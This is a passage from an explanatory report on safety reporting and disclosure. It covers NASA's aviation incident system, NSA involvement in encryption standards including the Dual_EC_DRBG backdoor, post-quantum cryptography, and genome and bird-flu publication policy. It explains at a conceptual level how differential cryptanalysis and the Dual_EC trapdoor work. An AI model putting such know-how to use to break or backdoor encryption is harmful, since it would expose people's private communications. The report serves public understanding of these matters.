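Other changes were simpler. At Pontiac, Michigan, pilots kept trying to land on a taxiway that ran beside the runway. After an alert, the words "taxiway only" were painted on it. In Florida, people who filed reports said that a cut in transmitter power from 50 watts to 10 had made it harder to talk to aircraft, and the FAA restored one of the transmitters to 50 watts.

Recipients of NASA's alerts often act, but not always because of the alert. Billings and colleagues counted 108 replies to the first 130 alerts. In 70 of these, the recipient had acted, was acting or planned to act, but in 19 of those 70 the work was already under way when the alert arrived. Between 2007 and 2016, NASA sent 2,100 alerts and received 887 replies. By Connell's figures, in about a third of these replies (roughly 290), the recipient had started or completed a correction in response to the alert.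 In another 21%, the recipient disputed the facts.

NASA also says the system contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts crews to essential duties during critical phases of flight. These claims are harder to check than the Pontiac paint example, because many people were working on the same problems. Reynard thinks it is reasonable to say that the system has prevented accidents, but admits that nobody can document the ones it prevented.

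Other countries copied the arrangement, beginning with Britain in 1982 and Canada in 1985. NASA now runs a similar system for American railways, and people have proposed one for incidents involving AI. The 2026 draft of the NIH biosafety rules includes confidential reporting of near misses, which would work in much the same way.

### What the number of reports cannot show

Reports rose sharply in 2023, and NASA called the increase a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but the increase could also mean that more incidents happened, because NASA does not know what share of incidents people report.

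If one airport had 200 dangerous incidents a year and people reported a quarter of them, NASA would receive 50 reports. If another had 600 and people reported a twentieth, NASA would receive 30, so the more dangerous airport would look safer.

Changes in how reports reach NASA also affect the total. Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, counts 254 reporting programmes at airlines and other operators, most of which forwarded reports to NASA electronically. Some of the growth since the 1990s therefore probably reflects easier transmission. Air traffic staff filed 34% of a sample of reports in 1976, but controllers filed only 3% in February 2026. By then controllers had their own reporting programme, so the drop does not mean they had stopped making mistakes.

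The reports may also be wrong. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, and people who have broken a rule have a motive to minimise their fault. The FAA advises that the data should not generally be used to work out trends or how incidents are distributed, but considers them useful for finding hazards that deserve further study. Two reports were enough to reveal the problem at Las Vegas, but even many more could not have established how often it occurred.

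### The pilot survey that NASA withheld

Voluntary reports cannot show how often such incidents occur, so NASA tried to measure their frequency with a large telephone survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. Interviewers asked a sample of pilots from the FAA's register how often particular events had happened to them recently and how much they had flown. For example, if 1,000 pilots had made a total of 40,000 flights and remembered eight bird strikes, the rate would be one for every 5,000 flights.

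Between 2001 and 2004, interviewers surveyed more than 20,000 pilots, most of them from airlines. Battelle, the research contractor that processed reports for the ASRS, also ran the survey. NASA spent about $11 million on the project, then wound it down without publishing the results.

The Associated Press spent more than a year trying to obtain the data under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2007 a senior NASA official, Thomas Luedtke, refused to release it, saying the results could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. The AP reported the refusal that October, citing an unnamed person familiar with the results who said pilots had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near-collisions and runway incursions as other government systems recorded. NASA had meanwhile told Battelle to return the data and delete its copies.

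Members of Congress objected, and NASA cancelled the deletion. On 31 October Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, told the House science committee that Luedtke had given the wrong reason and that NASA would release the data once it had protected the pilots' identities. But he also said nobody had properly validated the results. Jon Krosnick, a survey specialist at Stanford University who had helped design the project, defended its methods before the same committee.

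NASA published an edited version on 31 December 2007, as thousands of pages of tables that were hard to analyse by computer. Griffin told reporters that he saw little in them that should concern air travellers, and NASA did not plan to analyse them further.

NASA could not punish anyone in either project, which helps explain why pilots talked to it. The projects differed in what NASA had to do with the pilots' answers. Its agreement with the FAA required a quarterly report on the ASRS, and the advisory committee included people who would have noticed a missing report. NASA had far more freedom to decide whether and when to publish the survey results, and an official used that freedom to protect the airlines' reputation.

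Two outside reviews in 2009 gave both sides some support. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that NASA had designed the survey appropriately but that problems with the sample and other matters complicated the analysis. One difficulty was that a near-collision between two airliners can involve four pilots, so adding up their answers overstates the number of events.

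A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, was harsher. It criticised the wording of some questions and the make-up of the sample, and recommended against using the published data to calculate rates or trends. NASA's edits to protect pilots made such calculations even harder. These findings support Griffin's doubts about the numbers, but they do not justify the original refusal to release the data, since the committee could examine them only because NASA had been forced to publish them.

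## Encryption standards and the influence of a secret agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the US government's communications, intercepts those of other countries, and keeps most of its work secret. Since the 1970s it has also advised the National Bureau of Standards (NIST since 1988) on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Bureau wanted this advice because the NSA knew far more about codes. But the NSA gains when it can read other people's messages, so outsiders could not tell whether its advice made a standard stronger or weaker.

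### The Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 the Bureau asked the public for a method of encrypting the government's unclassified data. Few people responded, so it asked again in August 1974. IBM then submitted an algorithm (a fixed sequence of steps) that grew out of its work for banks. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that a thief who tapped the line to a bank's cash machine could copy the message that releases money and send it repeatedly until the machine was empty.

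The Bureau consulted the NSA, judged IBM's entry the best and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time (a bit is a 0 or a 1), in 16 rounds controlled by a 56-bit key. Each round mixes part of the key into half of those bits, then uses eight tables, called S-boxes, to replace each group of six bits in the result with four bits. Without the S-boxes, an attacker could find the key with simple algebra.

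Critics suspected that the NSA had shortened the key and planted a secret weakness in the tables. IBM had published the algorithm but not its reasons for the tables, and it told a Bureau workshop in 1977 that the NSA had asked it not to discuss them. A staff report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had helped indirectly with the tables. It concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made all the decisions. The full study was classified, so critics could not check these conclusions against it.

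### Trying every key

A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16, and each extra bit doubles that number. An attacker who has a message in both plain and encrypted form can try every key until one turns the plain version into the encrypted one.

At a workshop in August 1976, the Bureau's officials said that their existing computers would need 17,000 years to try every key, which implies about 134,000 keys per second. Most participants thought a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

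In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, settled the argument with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys per second. At that rate, searching all 7.2 × 10^16 keys would take just over nine days. The machine broke a message from a public challenge in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys.

| Key length | Time to try every key at 90 billion per second |
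|---|---|
| 48 bits | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | About 10^20 years |

According to a declassified internal history by Thomas Johnson, the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the 56-bit key was a compromise. Johnson also writes that officials asked whether a public standard could be strong enough to resist everything except a massive and expensive search. Such a standard would have suited the NSA, which had a duty to protect American data and a large budget for computers.

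The great majority of the scientists whom the Senate staff consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least the next five to ten years, and the machine that broke it came 20 years after the staff's report. Richard George, who worked on one of the NSA's evaluations in the 1970s, said much later that none of the teams had expected DES to last as long as it did, so they had not provided for a longer key (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011).

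### Why the tables were stronger than they looked

The suspicion about the tables turned out to be wrong. In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers described a powerful new attack (Biham and Shamir, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*). The attacker gets a device to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Because the device mixes the same key bits into both messages, the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. If a and b are the two messages, k is the key and ⊕ marks the positions where two strings of bits differ, then:

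(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key. If a table often turns that difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will pass through later rounds. Pairs that behave as predicted reveal bits of the key.

IBM's designers had chosen tables without strong tendencies of this kind. Each input difference corresponds to 32 pairs of inputs, and the designers required that no more than eight of the 32 produce the same output difference. Each table the difference passes through therefore cuts the attacker's chance of a correct prediction by a factor of at least four. Other design rules spread the difference across an average of at least 1.6 tables per round. Over 12 rounds that makes about 19 tables, so the chance is at most (1/4)^19, or roughly one in 275 billion,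 if the tables act independently.

Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could break 15 rounds faster than by trying every key, but the standard had 16. An improved attack reached all 16 rounds, but it required the target's own device to encrypt about 1.6 × 10^14 messages chosen by the attacker, or more than a million gigabytes.

Coppersmith revealed in 1994 that IBM had known of differential cryptanalysis by 1974. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the design of the DES tables would have exposed a method that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith helped design DES and was defending his own work, but anyone could check the published tables against his criteria. The tables were less resistant to linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, though that attack also needed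 trillions of encrypted messages.

DES became the usual way to encrypt civilian data. Federal agencies needed it for unclassified information, and the NSA recommended it to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. In 1990 Biham and Shamir called it the most widely used civilian system. Yet users waited 17 years for an explanation of its tables.

### Fifteen designs and a public contest

By the late 1990s DES needed a successor, and universities had many cryptographers who could judge one. In January 1997 NIST announced that it would choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) through an open contest. Entries had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and their designers had to explain their design choices. The winner had to be free to use worldwide.

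Fifteen designs from 12 countries qualified. When engineers from Deutsche Telekom presented theirs, MAGENTA, at the first conference in August 1998, cryptographers in the audience worked out an attack on it the same day. Researchers soon published weaknesses in several others, including LOKI97 and FROG. Many of these researchers had entered the competition themselves, which gave them a good reason to look hard for flaws in rival designs.

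NIST judged the entries mainly on security, then on efficiency (including speed and memory use) and on how simple and adaptable they were. In August 1999 it named five finalists. Coppersmith had worked on one of them, IBM's MARS, and Biham on another, Serpent. Nobody found a practical attack on any of the five. Serpent had the widest safety margin, with 32 rounds, but ran slowly in software. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, used only ten rounds with a 128-bit key, and published attacks could break versions with seven. But Rijndael ran quickly on almost everything, from smart cards to large computers. In an informal poll at the last conference, 86 participants favoured Rijndael and ten opposed it.

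NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published the standard in November 2001. Rijndael's lookup table comes from a short published formula, so anyone can check where the entries came from. The NSA took part openly by measuring how the finalists would perform in hardware and publishing the results.

The US government approved AES for classified information in 2003, and Intel began building AES instructions into its processors in 2010. Most of Intel's customers did not have to use a federal standard, but they benefited from a free algorithm that leading cryptographers had already tried to break.

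### A random-number generator with a possible hidden key

NIST set some standards without a contest. Computers make encryption keys with generators that stretch a little true randomness into a long stream of unpredictable numbers. An eavesdropper who can predict the stream can work out the keys, however strong the encryption is. In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

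Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy for a computer, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It calculates the point sQ and outputs most of it, then calculates sP and takes its next secret number from that.

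Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e such that P = eQ. An eavesdropper with that number can multiply the output by it:

e × sQ = s × eQ = sP

The Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Anyone who knows a number e such that P = eQ can multiply the point behind an output by e to get the generator's next secret number, and then predict all later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. A suitable e always exists, and nobody can tell from the two points whether someone knows it. The standard did not explain how the NSA had chosen the points.

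Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007 but stressed that they were not accusing anyone of planting a back door. NIST kept the generator in the standard. The standard let companies create their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones. The generator was also much slower than the other three, so companies had little technical reason to choose it.

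In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme that cost about $250 million a year and whose aims included influencing commercial encryption standards. *The New York Times* identified the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG as one of the programme's products. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it dropped it from the draft standard.

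Reuters had reported in December 2013 that the NSA had a $10 million contract with RSA, a security company, which made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. Nobody has published the secret number, so the case against the NSA is circumstantial, but it is strong.

A hidden key is also dangerous to its owner's allies. Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own value for Q. In 2015 Juniper discovered that an intruder had changed its code, and outside researchers found that one of the changes, made in 2012, had replaced Q. Whoever chose the new value could probably read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

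### The 2014 review and the case for the NSA

NIST asked its outside advisory board to review how it develops encryption standards. Seven experts took part, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, and Vint Cerf, a designer of the internet. Federal law on advisory committees prevented them from writing a joint report, so each wrote separately, and the board based its conclusions in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) on what they wrote.

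The experts found "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" behind the generator's inclusion. NIST acknowledged in its announcement that it had included the generator despite known concerns about its security. It had never formally investigated the episode, and it had only just made a first attempt to write down its procedures, more than 35 years after DES. The board recommended open competitions where appropriate, better records and more technical staff. It said NIST could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted".

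These were sensible remedies for NIST's weaknesses, but the review did not cover the NSA's own processes, so it could not establish what the NSA had intended. NIST completed new procedures in March 2016.

The board did not propose excluding the NSA. Federal law requires NIST to consult it, and the NSA now has a role in testing AI models too. There is also a serious case for using its expertise. In 1978 the National Science Foundation regarded the NSA as the only part of government with competent cryptographers. The NSA also designed the Secure Hash Algorithm, a standard for fingerprinting files, and made a small change to it in 1995 without explaining why. In 1998, French researchers published an attack that worked much better on the original than on the corrected version. Route Fifty quotes George's argument that the NSA wanted DES to be "as good as advertised" because American banks and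 agencies would depend on it.

Good advice and sabotage can look the same to outsiders. Both DES and Dual_EC_DRBG contained numbers that nobody would explain to the public. A contest handles this problem better than a promise does, because the NSA can still report a flaw but its word alone does not decide the result.

### Preparing for quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break the methods computers now use to agree on keys over the internet and to sign messages, but AES would need only longer keys. Nobody has built such a machine, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted data today and read it later if one is built. In December 2016 NIST invited designs that would resist both quantum and ordinary computers, and it accepted 69 into the first round. It held six public conferences between 2018 and 2025, according to NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017).

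One candidate, SIKE, lasted almost five years. It had unusually small keys, and on 5 July 2022 NIST moved it into a fourth round for further study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that used a 1997 theorem to break SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Earlier that year Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

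These breaks support the case for an open contest, since outsiders found the flaws before NIST had standardised either design. But experts had studied both designs for years without noticing the flaws, so some of the surviving designs may have similar ones.

In August 2024 NIST published three standards, listed in its *PQC Standardization Process* (2017). ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on different mathematics, but its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA.

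Suspicion persisted despite the openness. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had worked on rival designs, sued NIST in August 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA during the contest. He had a stake in the outcome, but the 2014 review should have made his request unnecessary.

### The position in late 2026

ML-KEM has no finished alternative. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC, which is based on different mathematics, as a backup and hoped to have a draft standard within about a year. NIST's October 2026 transition report still lists the HQC standard as under development, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

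This mattered more after 30 November, when the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. A group of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found it far from practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice grows, but both standards fix that dimension at 256. The group still expected the attack to improve and urged NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they were less efficient. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

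Government deadlines and purchasing are now speeding the adoption of quantum-resistant encryption. Otto reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Many companies had started before these deadlines. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, said more than half of its human traffic already used post-quantum key agreement.

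On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, without saying which. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies consulted the government on what to disclose and are not publishing their methods.

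This secrecy is reasonable because attackers could use the details before the old systems are replaced, but it also prevents outside cryptographers from checking the government's assurance that there is no immediate and widespread threat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST rather than the NSA should speak publicly for the government on encryption. It also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the companies stop their AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work.

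## When to publish biological data and results: the human genome and the bird flu papers

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide in 2026 how much to publish about weaknesses in encryption. Biologists had already faced similar decisions twice, and both times the research funders tried to settle them. In 1996 the funders of the Human Genome Project asked their laboratories to put new DNA sequence online within about a day. In 2011 a US government advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu.

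Early release soon became normal in large sequencing projects. Scientists and officials still disagree about limits on research with dangerous pathogens, and the US government rewrote its rules again in July 2026.

### Why the genome laboratories released data every day

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and set out to read the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA. At the time, biologists usually released data when they published a paper, if they released it at all. In UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, David Haussler, whose university put the draft genome on the web, recalls that successful investigators held on to their data for as long as they could. In the early 1990s NIH and the Department of Energy, which funded the American work, asked for data to be released within six months.

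John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States released data much faster than that. They were sequencing a nematode worm together and posted unfinished data so that other laboratories could use it and spot mistakes. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the daily release of human genome data back to this small group of worm biologists.

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, brought about 50 scientists and officials to a hotel in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the remaining 99% of the human genome. On a whiteboard, Sulston drafted the rules that became known as the Bermuda Principles. They appear in the *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* from HUGO, an international association of geneticists. Under the principles, large centres should release stretches of more than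 1,000 bases as soon as possible, in some centres automatically every day, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately.

The funders wanted daily release partly for practical reasons. Several countries were sharing the work, and laboratories would not repeat what they could see others had already done. The funders also did not want the few centres receiving very large grants to exploit the data before anyone else could see it.

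Another reason to put sequences on a public website was to make them harder to patent, since an invention must be new to earn a patent. In 1991 NIH itself had applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments whose function nobody knew. The patent office rejected the applications, and NIH dropped them in 1994, but companies were filing similar ones. The drug company Merck feared that other firms' patents would block its research, so it paid Waterston's team to release gene fragments within 48 hours. By August 1995 the team had released about 163,000.

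Some leading geneticists objected. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, stayed away from the meeting and told Waterston that nobody should have to accept "real-time release of raw data". He thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check whether its machines were working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams argued in *Science* that nightly release might suit a few big centres but not everyone. According to the official reports, the vote in Bermuda was unanimous, though Francis Collins, who ran NIH's genome programme, wrote "I think we agreed" in one part of his notes.

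The Sanger Centre, Sulston's laboratory near Cambridge, responded to the concern about quality by labelling its unfinished data as incomplete and possibly wrong. At a second Bermuda meeting in 1997, participants set a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases for finished sequence.

### Grants, and a rule about territory

Most of the people at the Bermuda meeting had no authority to bind their institutions. The principles gained force because NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. The Trust made daily release a condition of its grants in 1996, and NIH wrote rapid release into its first human sequencing grants that April. A year later, NHGRI, the NIH institute responsible for the project, set a 24-hour limit for releasing stretches of 2,000 bases or more. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release.

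NIH had less power over patents. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets grantees patent inventions made with federal money, so NIH could only discourage patents on raw sequence and watch for them. Its grantees seem to have complied anyway.

The laboratories also enforced data release among themselves, through a system that Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's genome institute, called "punishment by public humiliation". A centre could reserve a region of the genome for a year so that nobody else would work on it, but only up to about three times the amount of sequence it had released in the previous year. A centre that had kept its data private could therefore reserve nothing.

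In practice, few laboratories met the daily target. In 1997 some were releasing data only every three months because of technical problems, though this was still twice as fast as the old six-month rule. Maxson Jones and colleagues regard the 24-hour target as an ideal and think the change that mattered was releasing data well before publication.

### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Venter announced that he would lead a new company, soon named Celera Genomics, which would sequence the human genome in three years and sell access to the results. The public project, which had planned to finish in 2005, brought its schedule forward. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

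Different release rules gave Celera an advantage over the public project. Celera could download the public data every night and combine it with its own, but the public laboratories could not do the same with Celera's data. Academic researchers could use Celera's data free of charge if they did not redistribute it, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions were temporary because the public project was sequencing the same genes. Once it had released a gene, nobody needed Celera's permission to use it, and by 2003 it had released them all.

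The economist Heidi Williams used this overlap to measure how much the restrictions held back research and the development of diagnostic tests. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) she compared nearly 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with genes that the public project had released that year. By 2009 scientists had published an average of about 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene affects health or other traits, compared with 2.1 for each public gene. Companies and hospitals were offering diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and about 5% of the public ones.

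The public laboratories might have sequenced the most interesting genes first, which would explain part of that gap. Williams therefore also followed individual Celera genes over time and found that research on them increased after the restrictions ended. She estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. The gap remained in 2009, although the restrictions had lasted two years at most.

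This is the best evidence that early release did more than improve coordination. But Williams compared Celera's restrictions with a scenario in which the same genes were public from the start, and Celera might not have sequenced them without the hope of selling the data. Competition from Celera also probably sped up the public project. The results also do not apply to every kind of ownership. In a later study, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that gene patents had little effect on follow-on research, perhaps because a patent, unlike Celera's contracts, makes the sequence public.

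### Who may publish first

Daily release meant that anyone could download a genome and publish an analysis before the laboratories that had sequenced it could. This was a problem for those laboratories because scientists earn credit mainly by publishing papers.

The Wellcome Trust convened a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003 to deal with this. The participants kept rapid release and gave responsibilities to funders, data producers and users. Funders would support "community resource projects", which produce data mainly for others to use. Producers would release the data at once and publish a short description of what they planned to do with it. Users would cite that description and leave the producers a fair chance to publish the first overall analysis. For example, a biologist could study one gene in an unfinished mouse genome and publish the result straight away, but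 was expected not to publish a whole-genome analysis before the producers had a fair chance to. No law required this restraint, so it relied on courtesy and on journal editors willing to enforce it.

The Scientist's *Revisiting Bermuda* reports a proposal to apply the principle to all sequence data and to other international projects, such as a map of common genetic differences between people. Funders already expected the large centres they supported to release raw sequence within a week.

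### Data from people who can be identified

The published human genome combined DNA from several anonymous volunteers, so it revealed little about any of them. Later projects collected DNA and medical records from thousands of people. Releasing these data to everyone immediately could expose a participant's illnesses.

From about 2007, NIH put most such data under controlled access. Researchers apply to a committee, explain the purpose of their study and promise not to identify anyone. At first, NIH still published summary figures openly, such as how common a genetic variant was among patients with diabetes. In 2008 a team led by Nils Homer showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could use such figures to work out whether that person was in the group. NIH took the figures off the open web within days. Ten years later, it decided that the risk was small and made most of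 them public again.

NIH's 2014 genomic data policy allows up to six months between a laboratory's submission of human data and its release to other researchers, the kind of delay that the Bermuda meeting had tried to abolish. *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) finds that the commitment to open science has survived but that unrestricted daily release has had to adapt.

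Limits on sharing human data are still tightening. NIH proposed wider controls on data from human participants in December 2025 and had not finalized them a year later, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from selling large sets of sensitive personal data to certain countries. The Bermuda approach has survived best for data from mice and microbes, which raise none of these privacy problems.

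### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and two NIH-funded teams wanted to know whether that could change. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In August 2011 Fouchier sent his results to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

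The US government sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of mostly outside scientists that could not forbid publication. In November the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the details to researchers who needed them.

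No such system existed, and export controls and freedom of information law made one hard to build. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting, mostly of flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again in late March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly than news reports had suggested, since the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. The board had also heard new evidence that the results could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials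 had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

### What each side had right

Supporters of publication argued that the public health workers who might need the details were spread across dozens of countries, and no government could pick them all in advance. A laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt that found a worrying virus in poultry would need to know what to compare it with. The poorer countries where H5N1 was spreading also supplied many of the samples. Indonesia had stopped sharing its samples in 2007 because it saw little benefit in return, and it was unlikely to welcome a rule that kept the results in American hands. Leaving out details might not work either, since newspapers had already reported the most important finding,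 that the virus could adapt in this way.

Those who wanted restriction pointed out that a board can release a wrongly withheld paper a year later, but nobody can withdraw a published method. A pandemic would also kill people who had no say in the research and got nothing from it.

Many critics came to think that the experiments were a bigger danger than the papers, because a virus can escape from a laboratory whether or not anyone publishes. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. If a pandemic would kill between 20 million and 1.4 billion people, the expected number of deaths per laboratory per year is:

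- at the low end, 0.0001 × 20 million = 2,000
- at the high end, 0.001 × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million

Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions lowered the risk by many orders of magnitude. As with the early estimates of reactor accidents, nobody had enough experience to show who was right. But even if Lipsitch and Inglesby's low figure were 100 times too high, each laboratory's work would cause an expected 20 deaths a year, which few ethics committees would accept without a large and likely benefit.

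The benefits are also hard to measure. Surveillance laboratories have used such findings to assess new strains, but nobody has shown that the findings stopped an outbreak.

### From a pause to a ban, 2014 to 2026

After the dispute over the papers, the government began reviewing research before it produced results. In March 2012 it told federal agencies to check the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

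In 2014 federal laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax. That October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. People call this gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later exempted 10 of them.

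NIH ended the pause in December 2017. Under a new framework, a panel in its parent department would review any proposal that might create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen before NIH funded it. The panel saw only a handful of projects in the following years, because NIH staff had to decide which ones to send. It also worked in private, and the public learned from a 2019 report in *Science* that the panel had approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

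Covid-19 made the argument much more bitter, since some people believe the virus came from a laboratory and others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that made universities responsible for identifying risky projects, with federal review of the most dangerous. In January 2025 NIH told its grantees how it would apply the policy (*Implementation Update*, 2025). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to stop funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

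The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, but they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, ends federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and has any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers any biological agent, whereas the earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens.

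Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal might fall under the ban. If it might, their institution assesses it and an independent panel decides whether the ban applies. The panel can also check up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared to be outside the ban. Researchers whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

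On publication, the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review. But plans for approved projects can include warning a journal before submitting a paper, so an editor would be less likely to first learn of the problem from a finished manuscript.

In remarks published by VOA, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. defended the ban, saying the government should not fund research that could put Americans at risk. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) replied that the categories are so broad that halting research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

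Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the policy's wording. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports Lipsitch's view that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. The policy's text supports him, because it describes the banned research as unacceptable in any circumstances, but a footnote tells readers to weigh the possible benefits for new medicines when deciding what counts as banned. The article also reports that about half of the 40 projects officials paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

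Those projects were still on hold in mid-November 2026, when Harvard Medical School listed NIH's detailed guidance as pending. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, until 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January. NIH has also added restrictions elsewhere. In October it revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

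### Why openness was easier to establish

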